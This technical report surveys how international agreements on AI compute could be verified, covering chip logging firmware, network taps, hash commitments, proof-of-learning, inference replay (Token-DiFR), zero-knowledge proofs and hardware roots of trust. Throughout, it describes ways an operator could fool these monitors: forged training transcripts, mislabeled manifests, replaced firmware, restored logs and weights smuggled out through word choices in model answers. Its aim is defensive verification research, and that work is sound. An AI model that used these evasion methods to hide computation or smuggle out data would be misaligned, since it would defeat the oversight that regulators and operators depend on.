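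Using more chips for a shorter time does not help avoid detection either. The total chip time stays the same, and so does the expected number of snapshots, but the snapshots are spread over more chips, so an inspector is more likely to find one. Shavit proves that this strategy can never lower the chance of detection.

Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, perhaps on their government's orders. The inspectorate would then have to sample from all their chips as a single stock, which requires the larger numbers of inspections. These calculations cover only chips that the inspectorate knows about.

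### Obstacles on the chip

The operator must not be able to replace the logging firmware with a version that does not log. Shavit proposes that chips accept only firmware signed by their maker, and that makers sign only versions that log. NVIDIA used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Chips would also have to refuse older versions. They would have to report their firmware well before an inspection, or the operator could install the right version the night before. Whether these protections would stop a determined state depends on the security of the hardware.

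The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs put in different parts of the chip's memory. It could log the regions that the operator identifies, together with a copy of the running program, and the inspectorate could check later whether the two match. A more intrusive option would be for a trusted server to approve each program before the chip runs it, much as Apple approves iPhone apps.

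AI chips are also used for other work, such as climate modeling. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish such work from training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until someone finds one.

Chips already in use may lack the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues warn that fixing hardware flaws could mean replacing millions of chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

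### Hashing the traffic at the edge

Cankaya and colleagues avoid this expense by putting the logging outside the chips. They describe a "Secure Gateway Device" on the links between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. A large site would probably need many such devices. Guards, cameras and inspections would have to ensure that no other cable or radio link leads out.

Traffic from the internet usually arrives encrypted, and a gateway inside the facility decrypts it. The device can sit behind that gateway and hash the readable data. If an operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the operator keeps the keys so it can open the record later.

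1. Data passes through the device on its way into or out of the cluster.
2. The device collects the data into groups and hashes each group.
3. The hashes go to the inspectorate over a separate optical fiber. A passive splitter on this fiber sends the operator a copy of everything the inspectorate receives.
4. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived, so neither has to rely on the device's clock.
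5. The operator keeps the original data, or whatever it needs to reproduce that data exactly.

An optical splitter divides the light in one fiber between two others. The simplest kind is just fused fibers, with no electronics that could run hidden software, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the hashes it receives through the splitter. If the hashing device sent the inspectorate customer data along with the hashes, the operator would find the extra data on the fiber.

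The inspectorate can therefore supply the hashing processor without the operator having to trust it. The inspectorate still has to make sure that the processor works as intended inside somebody else's building. The device also has to limit hidden messages in ordinary traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues expect some capacity for them to remain.

Similar equipment already works at high speed in Frankfurt, where Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp traffic on its exchange network, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Hashing should be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips answering customers' requests would send out about 40 GB, or 320 gigabits, a second. Twelve hashing circuits could handle about 410 gigabits a second and would take up roughly 13% of a programmable chip that costs about $4,000.

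No one has yet shown the complete device working. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, several thousand times too slow for such a cluster. They note that faster versions of the components exist, including commercial network cards and an earlier traffic-filtering device that handled 100 gigabits a second. Amodo's 400-gigabit prototype also suggests that speed will not be the main difficulty.

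### How much traffic goes into one hash

Networks send data in small units called frames. The parties have to agree on how many frames go into each hash, which Cankaya and colleagues call the *hashing boundary*. Hashing every frame separately would give the inspectorate an enormous number of hashes to store. If one hash covered a month of traffic, storage would be trivial, but opening it would mean producing and checking the whole month's traffic.

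In their example, each hash covers 150 frames. A language model answers one prompt with 120 tokens (short pieces of text) and then a second with 70, and sends each token in its own frame.

| Hash | Frames it covers |
|---|---|
| *h*₁ | All 120 tokens of the first answer and the first 30 of the second |
| *h*₂ | The last 40 tokens of the second answer and the next 110 frames of other traffic |

The operator knows the hashing boundary and receives every hash through the splitter, so it can build a lookup table as the traffic flows. When the inspectorate challenges *h*₁, the operator looks it up and finds that it needs both prompts, all of the first answer and part of the second. It sends these to the isolated environment, whose computers rebuild the 150 frames, hash them and compare the result with *h*₁. The packaging around the text must also match the original.

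Larger groups also protect against guessing. A language model typically has only about 200,000 tokens to choose from, so an attacker could identify a single hashed token by trying them all. Cankaya and colleagues consider an attacker with one specialized machine that computes 2 × 10^14 hashes a second. In a month it could try about 5.2 × 10^20 inputs, enough to find any sequence of three tokens. Ordinary language is predictable, so if only 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one, the machine could recover a sequence of almost seven. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or putting about 100 frames into each hash.

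Unpredictable details in the packaging, such as the exact time of a response, would also make guessing harder. But an operator might remove such details to save storage, so larger groups are safer.

### The manifest

The device hashes a stream of bytes regardless of what they mean. One hash may cover the end of a customer's answer, part of a software update and the beginning of a data file. An inspectorate that has only the hashes cannot tell which ones relate to training, and might have to challenge a long stretch of traffic to obtain one complete file.

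The operator's manifest supplies this information. The *System overview* suggests two versions of the manifest. The public version goes to the inspectorate and contains only general labels, for example that one range of hashes is an answer to a customer and the next is a file download. The private version stays with the operator until a challenge and can include the actual tokens and other details needed to repeat the computation.

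For job 1182, a public manifest might look like this:

| Hashes | Operator's label |
|---|---|
| 50,001–58,000 | Training data for job 1182, incoming |
| 58,001–58,040 | Status reports, outgoing |
| 58,041–61,500 | Weights from job 1182, outgoing |

These labels help the inspectorate choose what to challenge. If the agreement restricts training on certain kinds of data, the inspectorate can concentrate on the first range. The labels are only claims by the operator, but a challenge can show that one is false, for example if the opened data for a hash labelled as a status report turns out to be model weights.

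The operator should also lodge a hash of the private manifest on the same schedule as the other records. Otherwise, it could revise the manifest after learning which hashes the inspectorate had chosen, and correct the false labels before they were detected.

### Storage for a year of traffic

Cankaya and colleagues work through a deliberately wasteful case in which a data center has 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second all year. Each token is sent in its own frame with about 200 bytes of overhead, and each frame has its own hash.

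| Stored data | Calculation | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 6.3 × 10^15 hashes × 32 bytes | 200 PB |
| Full records | 6.3 × 10^15 tokens × 200 bytes | 1,260 PB |

The full records would fill 45,000 hard disks of 28 TB. At €500 each, the price in early 2026, the disks would cost about €22.5 million. A hundred thousand H100s at $30,000 each cost $3 billion, so the disks would add less than 1%. This does not include electricity, spare copies or the machines that hold the disks. An operator will want at least one spare copy if it fails a challenge whenever it loses a record. The total cost also grows with each year of records that the agreement requires the operator to keep.

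A sensible operator would store much less. Three bytes are enough to identify one of 200,000 tokens. If the operator could rebuild the packaging exactly from a template and a few details, a year of text would take up about 19 PB instead of 1,260 PB. The disks would then add about 0.01% to the cost of the chips. Using a different method, Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs roughly 0.01% or less of what it costs to run the model on it.

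Putting 150 frames in each hash would reduce the total size of the hashes from 200 PB to 1.3 PB. The inspectorate would need far less data if the device arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree and delivered one signed root an hour. The operator would then store the individual hashes and supply an inclusion proof with each opened record. The *System overview* raises the idea of having taps sign such roots, so that the operator cannot drop commitments on their way to the inspectorate. However, the integrity of each hour's entries would depend on the device alone until the hour was over.

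### How long to keep the data

A commitment can be used to check content only while the operator still has the data behind it. But an archive of everything that passes through a data center is dangerous because it may contain medical records, trade secrets or classified material. Some AI companies also promise certain customers that they will not retain any data.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to reduce the risk:

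- Small customers could be exempt, on the assumption that a large violation would require too many of them to collude.
- Large customers could keep their own data and produce it when the inspectorate asks.
- The operator could delete data after a short time, perhaps days, if the checks find no discrepancies.
- The archive could be encrypted and remain in the customer's own country.
- The operator could keep only a small random sample.

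Under the last option, the inspectorate would pick hashes blindly soon after receiving them, and the operator would keep only the records behind those hashes. If the inspectorate picked one in 10,000, the operator's 1,260 PB would shrink to 126 TB, which fits on five disks. The operator would already have committed to the data, so it could not change the chosen records. Baker and colleagues point out, however, that it could adjust its later work in response to the choices.

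Deleting the rest would also prevent later checks on it. The *System overview* recommends keeping records partly so that the inspectorate can examine them again with better software. An operator trying to deceive the inspectorate would then have to anticipate tests not yet written. Long retention seems worthwhile for training runs, which are few and matter most to the agreement. For customers' conversations, companies and privacy regulators may accept only a short retention period or a small sample.

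### Why 3,200 challenges are enough

Suppose one record in a thousand is false. A random challenge misses the false records with probability 0.999. The chance that 3,200 random challenges all miss is

0.999^3200 ≈ 0.04,

so the chance that at least one of them finds a false record is about 96%. The total number of records does not appear in the calculation, because a random draw depends only on the proportion of false ones. In a small log the odds are slightly better, since the inspectorate does not draw the same record twice. With 10 false records among 10,000, the same number of challenges would find at least one with a probability of about 98%.

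The required number depends heavily on how rare the false records are:

| Share of false records | Challenges for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

A rough rule for the number of challenges is three divided by the share of false records. Fewer challenges may still deter an operator that has much to lose. With 100 challenges, an operator with one false record in a thousand would have a 9.5% chance of being caught.

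Cheating on one record in a thousand would still matter in a large data center. If each record represented the same amount of computation, that share would be 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP a year for 100,000 H100s running at full speed, enough for about ten training runs the size of GPT-3's.

Some records represent more computation than others, though. A data center that serves customers sends out traffic in proportion to its work, but a training run may compute for weeks and send out little except a file of weights at the end. A one-terabyte file sent in full-size frames would account for only about one in ten million of the hashes in the worst-case data center. If the operator falsely labeled that file, 3,200 random challenges would have a 0.03% chance of hitting it. Random challenges to network traffic are therefore much better at finding widespread misreporting than a single important event.

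Shavit's design has less of this weakness because snapshots accumulate in proportion to chip time. A training run that occupies 1% of the chips will produce about 1% of the snapshots, whatever it sends over the network. But each of Shavit's inspections needs a person to handle a chip, whereas computers can process network challenges automatically. The *System overview* describes a system that would screen millions of workloads a day.

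### Taps inside the data center

Taps at the edge record what goes in and out. As Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, the taps do not directly detect secret computing, but they are meant to stop its results from leaving unrecorded. This approach works best where the operator can account for all outgoing data by repeating the computation on the incoming data. During training, most communication happens inside the building, as the chips combine their updates after each step.

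Baker and colleagues propose taps on these internal connections as one of six independent layers of verification. Another is logging on the chips themselves, and the rest range from power meters to whistleblower programs. The taps would log random samples of the data moving between servers, and possibly between individual chips, including the small programs that tell the chips what to calculate. Computers secured by both sides would check whether the samples fit the job the operator had declared.

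The connections between individual chips are the best place to observe training, but also the hardest to tap. They carry about a terabyte a second over proprietary links, and the chips' memory comes in the same package as the processor, so adding a tap would require redesigning the hardware. Connections between servers carry about 100 GB a second and use more open standards, so taps there would be easier to add but would capture less of the computation. Even at that speed, a full recording from one tap would fill a one-terabyte disk every ten seconds, which is why Baker and colleagues rely on random samples.

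No one has yet solved how to tell from the samples whether a cluster ran only the declared program. The taps would also need readable data, so the operator would have to leave internal traffic unencrypted or supply the keys for checking. The most precise version might require making and installing millions of taps, one for every AI chip.

The *System overview* takes a middle course. In data centers that answer customers' requests, it would draw a boundary around each group of a few hundred chips and tap the links that cross it. The heaviest traffic would stay inside the boundary, so the taps would not have to handle it. A training run may need a boundary around the whole cluster, or much faster taps on the internal network. Amodo is testing whether it can split the light on such fast links without disturbing them.

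### Choosing between chips and cables

| | Chip firmware (Shavit) | Taps at the edge (Cankaya and colleagues) | Taps inside (Baker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Parts of the weights, at random moments | All traffic in and out | Samples of the data and programs moving between servers or chips |
| Existing data centers | Many older chips lack the security features | Can use existing chips | Possible between servers; new hardware needed between chips |
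| Privacy | Inspectorate receives hashes and examines some chips | Inspectorate receives hashes; small groups of frames are open to guessing | Samples stay on computers that both sides have secured |
| Main costs | Pauses in training, stored transcripts, chip inspections | Stored traffic, guards for the building and its cables | Possibly millions of taps, and computers to analyze the samples |
| Time to deploy | Years if operators need new chips | Months for a demonstration device; no tested date for full use | Depends on unsolved research problems |

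Shavit's design collects the more useful evidence for an agreement on training, since a snapshot comes directly from the model in training. Baker and colleagues likewise rate on-chip methods as the most revealing, because outside devices provide only indirect evidence of what the chips are doing. They also rate on-chip methods as the hardest to secure, since the same chip does the work and produces the evidence about it.

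Taps could be ready sooner. The *System overview* sets goals of installing the equipment in weeks or months and keeping its cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these goals. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration, which could be as simple as one server behind one device. Securing every cable in a building with 100,000 chips would be a much larger project.

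Governments could start with network taps at existing data centers and require logging firmware in chips sold later. With both in place, each log would limit what the operator could claim about the other. If a chip logged the hash of a snapshot on March 4, the training data behind that snapshot must either have entered the data center earlier, in traffic the operator had already committed to, or have come from another job inside. If the operator invented a harmless dataset in April to explain the snapshot, it would have no hashes from before March 4 to match that dataset.

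## Experiments on checking an opened record

Suppose inspectors challenge a snapshot of weights that a chip logged on March 4, during job 1182. The operator hands over a file whose hash matches the logged one, so the inspectors have the same weights the chip logged. They do not yet know whether those weights came from the harmless training run described in the operator's transcript. To find out, they have to repeat some of the computation or check a mathematical proof of it.

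### Re-running parts of a training run

Shavit considers it unworkable to repeat the whole job, though that would be the most direct test. It would take as much computing as the original run, require the operator to reveal its data and weights, and probably not reproduce the results exactly because of small hardware effects. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) add in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government repeating every run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

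Inspectors can check a training record by re-running samples of it. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed this under the name *proof-of-learning*, as a way to settle who owns a model. Developers routinely save copies of a model's weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. A person who claims to have trained the model hands over the checkpoints, the data and the settings. The checker loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data up to the next, and sees whether the result is close to the recorded checkpoint. Researchers later found ways to fool these checks.

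Ownership disputes are also easier to handle than treaty verification. In a dispute, proof-of-learning only has to resist cheats who use less computing than the original run took, since anyone willing to use more could train their own model. A state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use that much computing to produce a convincing false transcript.

The comparison needs some tolerance for hardware noise. If *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are two recorded checkpoints and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the result of the re-run, Choi and colleagues measure the error as

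‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)

The error is the distance between the two runs' final weights, divided by the average distance the weights moved during the runs. If both runs moved the weights 10 units and ended half a unit apart, the error is 5%. The threshold must be loose enough that honest operators don't fail because of noise, but loosening it too far leaves room for forgery.

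Suppose job 1182 had 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the operator invented 50 of them. If inspectors re-ran 20 random segments, they would have about a 64% chance of picking at least one invented segment. This would take 2% of the original computing, or about 82 H100s for a day. For a 95% chance, they would have to re-run about 58 segments.

### Committing to the data before training

A transcript is easy to fake if the operator can choose every part of it afterwards. Most crudely, the operator could claim that training began with the finished weights. It could also claim a starting point that looks random but lies close to the finished weights, and Choi and colleagues note that statistical tests for randomness are too loose to rule this out. Or it could reorder or slightly alter the training examples so that each step pushes the weights toward the finished ones. A re-run might not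 expose such a transcript, because the operator could have actually run the training it describes.

Choi and colleagues therefore have the operator fix the order of the data and the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, before training. With lodged commitments, the procedure could work like this:

1. The operator hashes its training data and settings and lodges the result.
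2. The inspectorate replies with a random number.
3. An agreed rule turns that number into the starting weights and the order of the data.
4. The operator trains the model and lodges a hash of each checkpoint.

The operator now has to declare its training data before it knows the initial weights. If it secretly trains on other data, it must later find a false training history that starts from the prescribed weights, uses the declared data in the prescribed order, and ends at weights it has already committed to. That looks very hard, but nobody has proved it impossible, and Choi and colleagues present their methods as a first proposal for other researchers to try to break.

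The rules should also require an operator to account for every commitment with a finished run or a recorded cancellation. Otherwise it could lodge commitments to ten datasets and decide later which one to present. A developer that changes its data partway through a run would have to lodge the change before using the new data.

### Signs that a model has just seen the data

Re-running covers only a few segments. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test that inspectors can apply to all of them. It relies on the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. They define how strongly weights *W* have memorized an example *d* as

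*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on *d*

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In experiments with GPT-2 and two models from the Pythia family, memorization of a segment's data was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and then faded. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters (weights) than in one with 70 million. It also appeared when GPT-2 went through the same data twice.

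If the operator invented a checkpoint without training on the claimed data, this peak should be missing. A related test estimates how much of the data the operator skipped. Inspectors measure how much memorization of each claimed example rose during the segment and compare the increases with those for unseen texts. If 4% of the claimed examples have increases below the cutoff for the lowest 10% of unseen texts, the operator skipped at most about 40% of the claimed examples.

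These tests need only a sample of the data. Choi and colleagues report that the added computing was as little as 1.3% of the original run's, and that their methods together caught all the attacks they knew of from proof-of-learning research.

They accept, however, that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the true one in only a few examples. This hardly matters for a limit on total computing, but it matters much more if an agreement forbids certain training data, because a few thousand documents on pathogens would be a tiny part of a large dataset.

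### Replaying a model's answers

Answering a prompt takes far less computing than training a model, so inspectors who have the weights can repeat the whole calculation, but their result may still differ from the recorded one. Chips round numbers, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* does not always equal *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and the other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although the settings removed all deliberate randomness.

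A regenerated answer may not match a hash of the original network traffic, since a single different token changes the hash. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched in replays that followed the recorded text. At 98%, a 120-token answer would match in full only about 9% of the time, if mismatches were independent. An operator therefore has to store the answer tokens as well as the prompts, unless its software makes the calculation exactly repeatable.

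#### Measuring how far off a token is

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR method distinguishes rounding errors from larger deviations. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Much of the software that runs such models then adds random noise, derived from a seed, and picks the token with the highest total. Inspectors who know the seed can recreate the noise.

1. They feed the prompt and the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model. It can process the whole text at once, often three to five times as fast as writing it.
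2. For each possible token at each position, they compute the total *z* = score + *T* × noise, where *T* is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness the model uses.
3. They subtract the recorded token's total from the highest total: *δ* = *z*(best) − *z*(recorded).
4. They average *δ* over many tokens and compare the result with honest runs.

If the trusted copy gives the recorded token the highest total, *δ* is zero. If it gives "lower" a total of 7.31 and the recorded word "reduce" 7.30, rounding could easily explain the difference. A total of 4.1 for the recorded word would be suspicious.

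Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each configuration. Some configurations were legitimate variations that used other chips or divided the work differently. In others, they compressed the model's working memory, used the wrong seed, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or rounded the weights to 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run.

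For the two 8-billion-parameter models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed. Detecting compressed working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The 30-billion-parameter model was harder to check because honest runs on different chips varied more. For that model, the basic version of the test could not reliably detect the higher temperature unless the checker used the same chips and software as the provider. An inspectorate should therefore own some of every type of chip it expects to check.

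Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. One legitimate software package made the largest model deviate about as much as compressing its working memory did, and Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main comparison. Treaty parties would need to agree on a list of permitted software before the first challenge, or an operator could blame a failed check on an unusual program.

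Fixing the seed makes the test harder to defeat. A simpler test measures only how probable the recorded text is under the claimed model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until the average probability looked right, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

In further tests, compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations revealed the use of 4-bit weights after only two tokens. But a cheat can write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards and obtain valid fingerprints, so fingerprints work best alongside a check on how the model chose its words. Neither method yet has results for speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

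#### Searching answers for hidden data

The same kind of replay can limit the theft of model weights through a model's answers. Someone who controls a server could choose among plausible words so that ordinary-looking answers encode pieces of the weights. A network tap would record the text accurately but not reveal the hidden message. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use replay with a known seed to detect this manipulation, because fixing the seed leaves few legitimate choices of words.

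They evaluated the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, a thief avoiding detection would be limited to less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. They estimated that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. An operator using customers' answers to smuggle out the weights from a secret training run would face a similar delay.

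The rate of false alarms is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in their summary and as 0.01% in their list of results. A million checks of honest output would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second, and a treaty body could hardly investigate 10,000.

### Where the replay would take place

Rinberg and colleagues run their checks on a separate server, with its own hardware and software, to avoid slowing down the machines that serve customers. Under a treaty, that server would hold the operator's weights and perhaps its training data, so the operator would not want the inspectorate to control it. But the inspectorate could not trust results from a server that only the operator controlled.

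Shavit proposes checking the operator's transcript on a neutral cluster, a group of computers that both sides trust. The inspectorate would learn the result without direct access to the data. The *System overview* instead proposes an isolated auditing environment on the operator's premises, controlled by both sides.

The check releases only a verdict in a fixed format, which strictly limits leaks. A verdict with four possible values, always released at a set time, carries at most two bits. Even 3,200 challenges could reveal no more than 800 bytes, about a paragraph of text, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes.

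If the checks run on a neutral cluster, the operator has to let its most valuable files leave the building. If they run in an environment on the operator's premises, the inspectorate faces the risk that somebody has altered the computers so that false records pass. Both sides could test for this by submitting some transcripts they know to be false. In either location, the computers would have to include the types of chip used for the original work, and enough of them to re-run segments of large training runs.

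### Proofs that replace a replay

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Perry and Zhukov use in their warhead passports, could let the operator avoid putting the weights on a shared computer. The operator would run the calculation on its own machines and send the inspectorate a proof that the result is correct.

The obstacle has been cost. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that greatly reduces it. A company first commits to a model's weights. It can then prove that those weights produced a particular answer, without revealing them. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these measurements:

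| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model; enough for about 16 million requests |
| Prove an answer | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Store the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Check that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |

The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, compared with about nine seconds for FlashProve, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

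Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it, according to Anthropic. Pogorelec gives about 72 times across all runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. No operator could do this for every answer, but inspectors need only a sample. One H100 could prove 3,200 answers of 1,024 tokens in a little over eight hours. The proofs would take up about 60 GB, and one ordinary processor could check them in about 15 hours.

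A proof of this kind shows that the committed weights give the recorded answer, but not when or on which chips the calculation ran. The operator could produce the proof months later, so inspectors would still need the lodged hash to date the answer. The proof hides the weights but not the conversation, so customers' text would probably still need protection.

The inspectorate would also have to trust the software. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build FlashProve, and the team used the proof checker Lean to prove the protocol's main security properties. A slow reference verifier written in Lean gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof, but the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. Anthropic calls the work intermediate progress and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance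 with requirements to slow AI development.

#### A faster check with a weaker guarantee

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, give up some certainty to save time. The operator puts all the intermediate values of a calculation into a Merkle tree and lodges the root. The checker then picks a random value *a*ⱼ in the model's output and tests whether it follows from the values that feed into it:

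*a*ⱼ = φ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ are the model's weights and φ is a fixed function. The checker then picks one of the values *a*ᵢ, tests it the same way, and continues back to the original input. Testing isolated values would be less effective, because discrepancies usually appear only in a model's later layers. A complete path also ties the output to an input that the operator cannot change.

Generating a proof takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for older cryptographic systems. In experiments with the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, the test caught every model that behaved very differently from the claimed one. Several attempts to forge the intermediate values also failed. The formal argument covers only the substitution of a substantially different model, so a slightly altered version might pass. The method also reveals some of the model's values,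 so an operator with a secret model would still want the check run in the auditing environment.

Anchuri and colleagues also show how to settle a dispute between two computers that report different results, provided one of them is honest. The checker repeatedly narrows the disagreement, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. An operator and an inspectorate could use a similar method after a failed replay, once they had ruled out rounding errors.

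### Proving a training run

Baker and colleagues reported that a zero-knowledge proof of training would require roughly 500,000 times as much computing as the training run itself. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a different design that they argue could cut the overhead on training to between 2% and 10%. Nobody has yet built the complete system.

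Earlier systems convert a model's numbers into an exact form of arithmetic that suits cryptographic proofs. They therefore prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The new design would check the chips' actual rounded arithmetic, and only at random points:

1. Before training, the operator commits to the model's structure, the data and the starting weights.
2. At each step, the chips compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer and add them to a hash chain. Taps owned by the inspectorate hash the traffic between servers.
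3. Once the chain is fixed, the inspectorate randomly selects steps to challenge.
4. The operator loads the stored weights and repeats each selected step on its own chips. It then proves in zero knowledge that sampled values match the committed roots and follow correctly from one another.

The taps are essential because, without an independent record, an operator could commit to a consistent calculation unrelated to the work on its chips.

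The repeated step must give exactly the same bits, so the design removes numerical noise, which Token-DiFR tolerates. Removing this noise accounts for most of the expected overhead. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, exact repeatability slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. When developers split single layers across several chips, as they often do for very large models, the existing repeatable settings cut communication speed between those chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software for this case.

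For a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the estimated added cost is $2 million to $10 million, not counting the work of producing the proofs. Each copy of the weights would take up 810 GB, so keeping the latest 100 steps would take 81 TB. To let inspectors challenge any step in the run, the operator would have to store far more or be able to recreate the missing steps exactly from its checkpoints.

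Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029, and list thirteen open problems. The design does not yet cover runs spread over several data centers or traffic between chips in the same server. It also excludes mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include several of the largest open models.

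### Which records inspectors could check now

Model answers are the most practical records to check today. A checker who may use the model's weights can replay the answers, though the parties would still have to build an auditing environment for this. If the operator keeps the weights secret, the checker can verify a sample of proofs instead.

Inspectors can check records of small training runs by re-running segments and looking for signs of memorization. These methods are plausible but unproven for the largest runs. Choi and colleagues worked with models hundreds of times smaller than today's largest, and replaying even one segment of a large run may require a cluster similar to the original to keep numerical noise low.

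Reinforcement learning is even harder to check. The model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Because these answers are part of the training data, the operator cannot commit to that data in advance, and inspectors would have to check both how the model produced the answers and how the scores changed its weights. Token-DiFR might help them check the answers if the operator recorded the seed and exact version of the weights behind each one, but the weights change throughout the run. The answers may also depend on web searches or other programs whose results nobody can reproduce later, so the operator would have to log those results too.

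Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning for their most capable models, so an agreement could not simply exempt it. An exemption would also give an operator a reason to label a forbidden run as reinforcement learning. Until better tests exist, governments may have to limit how many chip-hours an operator can report as reinforcement learning.

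## Hardware roots of trust and the reports of their failure

Replaying a training run tests whether the operator's transcript leads to the weights whose hash the inspectorate holds, but not whether the chip hashed the weights it was training. An operator that controls the logging firmware could make a chip log snapshots of a harmless model while it trains a forbidden one, and support those snapshots with a genuine transcript of the harmless run.

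In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) writes that in such self-reports "the witness is also the suspect", and compares them to a logbook written by an aircraft's own crew. A flight recorder is more credible because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. A hardware root of trust should make a compute log more like a flight recorder. It is a small component, and the rest of the machine depends on its keys and on the code it runs first.

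### Keys and firmware

The maker gives each chip its own secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. As long as the secret key has never left the chip, a signature made with it shows the inspectorate which chip a hash came from, rather than only that someone in the data center sent it.

The first code a chip runs sits in read-only memory, where nobody can change it after manufacture. This code checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware and refuses to start anything unsigned. Old firmware passes this check too, even if it has a known flaw or no logging. Many chips therefore record a minimum version number in fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore, and reject anything older.

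AMD protects its server processors in a second way, which *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) examines. The key that signs a processor's reports depends on the firmware version. In simplified form, the key for version *v* is the hash of the key for the next version:

*k*ᵥ = H(*k*ᵥ₊₁)

Each firmware version can derive the keys of older versions but not those of newer ones, so a processor with outdated firmware should be unable to pass as up to date.

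### Registers and counters

Most servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with special registers. Software cannot set these registers to a value of its choice. It can only extend them:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

The measurement is usually the hash of a program that is about to start. The register's final value depends on every measured program and on their order, as in a hash chain. If the operator replaces the logging program, the register ends up with a different value, and the replacement cannot restore the expected value without breaking the hash function.

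Restarting the machine resets most of these registers, so an operator could restart a server and load programs it would rather report. But a TPM counts restarts and includes the count in its signed reports. An inspectorate that saw the count rise from 12 to 13 could ask for an explanation.

A *monotonic counter* can go up but never down, which protects a log against being replaced with an old copy. Suppose the operator copies its log on Monday and restores that copy on Friday to remove four days of hourly entries. If every entry includes the counter's value, the restored log ends at 5,000 while the counter is at 5,096. Frequent use can wear out the counter. One rated for 100,000 changes would last 11 years at one change an hour, but only 28 hours at one a second.

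Attested append-only memory (A2M), which Chun and colleagues proposed in 2007, keeps a small log inside the trusted device. Users can add entries and request signed copies, but the device never signs two different entries with the same number. After signing "4,096 chips" as entry 57 for one state, it will not sign "409 chips" as entry 57 for another. TrInc, a simpler design from 2009, needs only a counter and a key in the trusted device. It signs each message together with a counter value that it will never use again.

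An inspectorate that receives hourly hashes already has an append-only record in its own archive. Counters and A2M would therefore matter most for entries whose hashes the operator has not yet sent, and for isolated data centers where the chips would store their hashes until an inspector came.

### What attestation can establish

Attestation combines these parts. An inspectorate could use it to check a logging device as follows:

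1. The device extends its registers with a hash of each program it starts.
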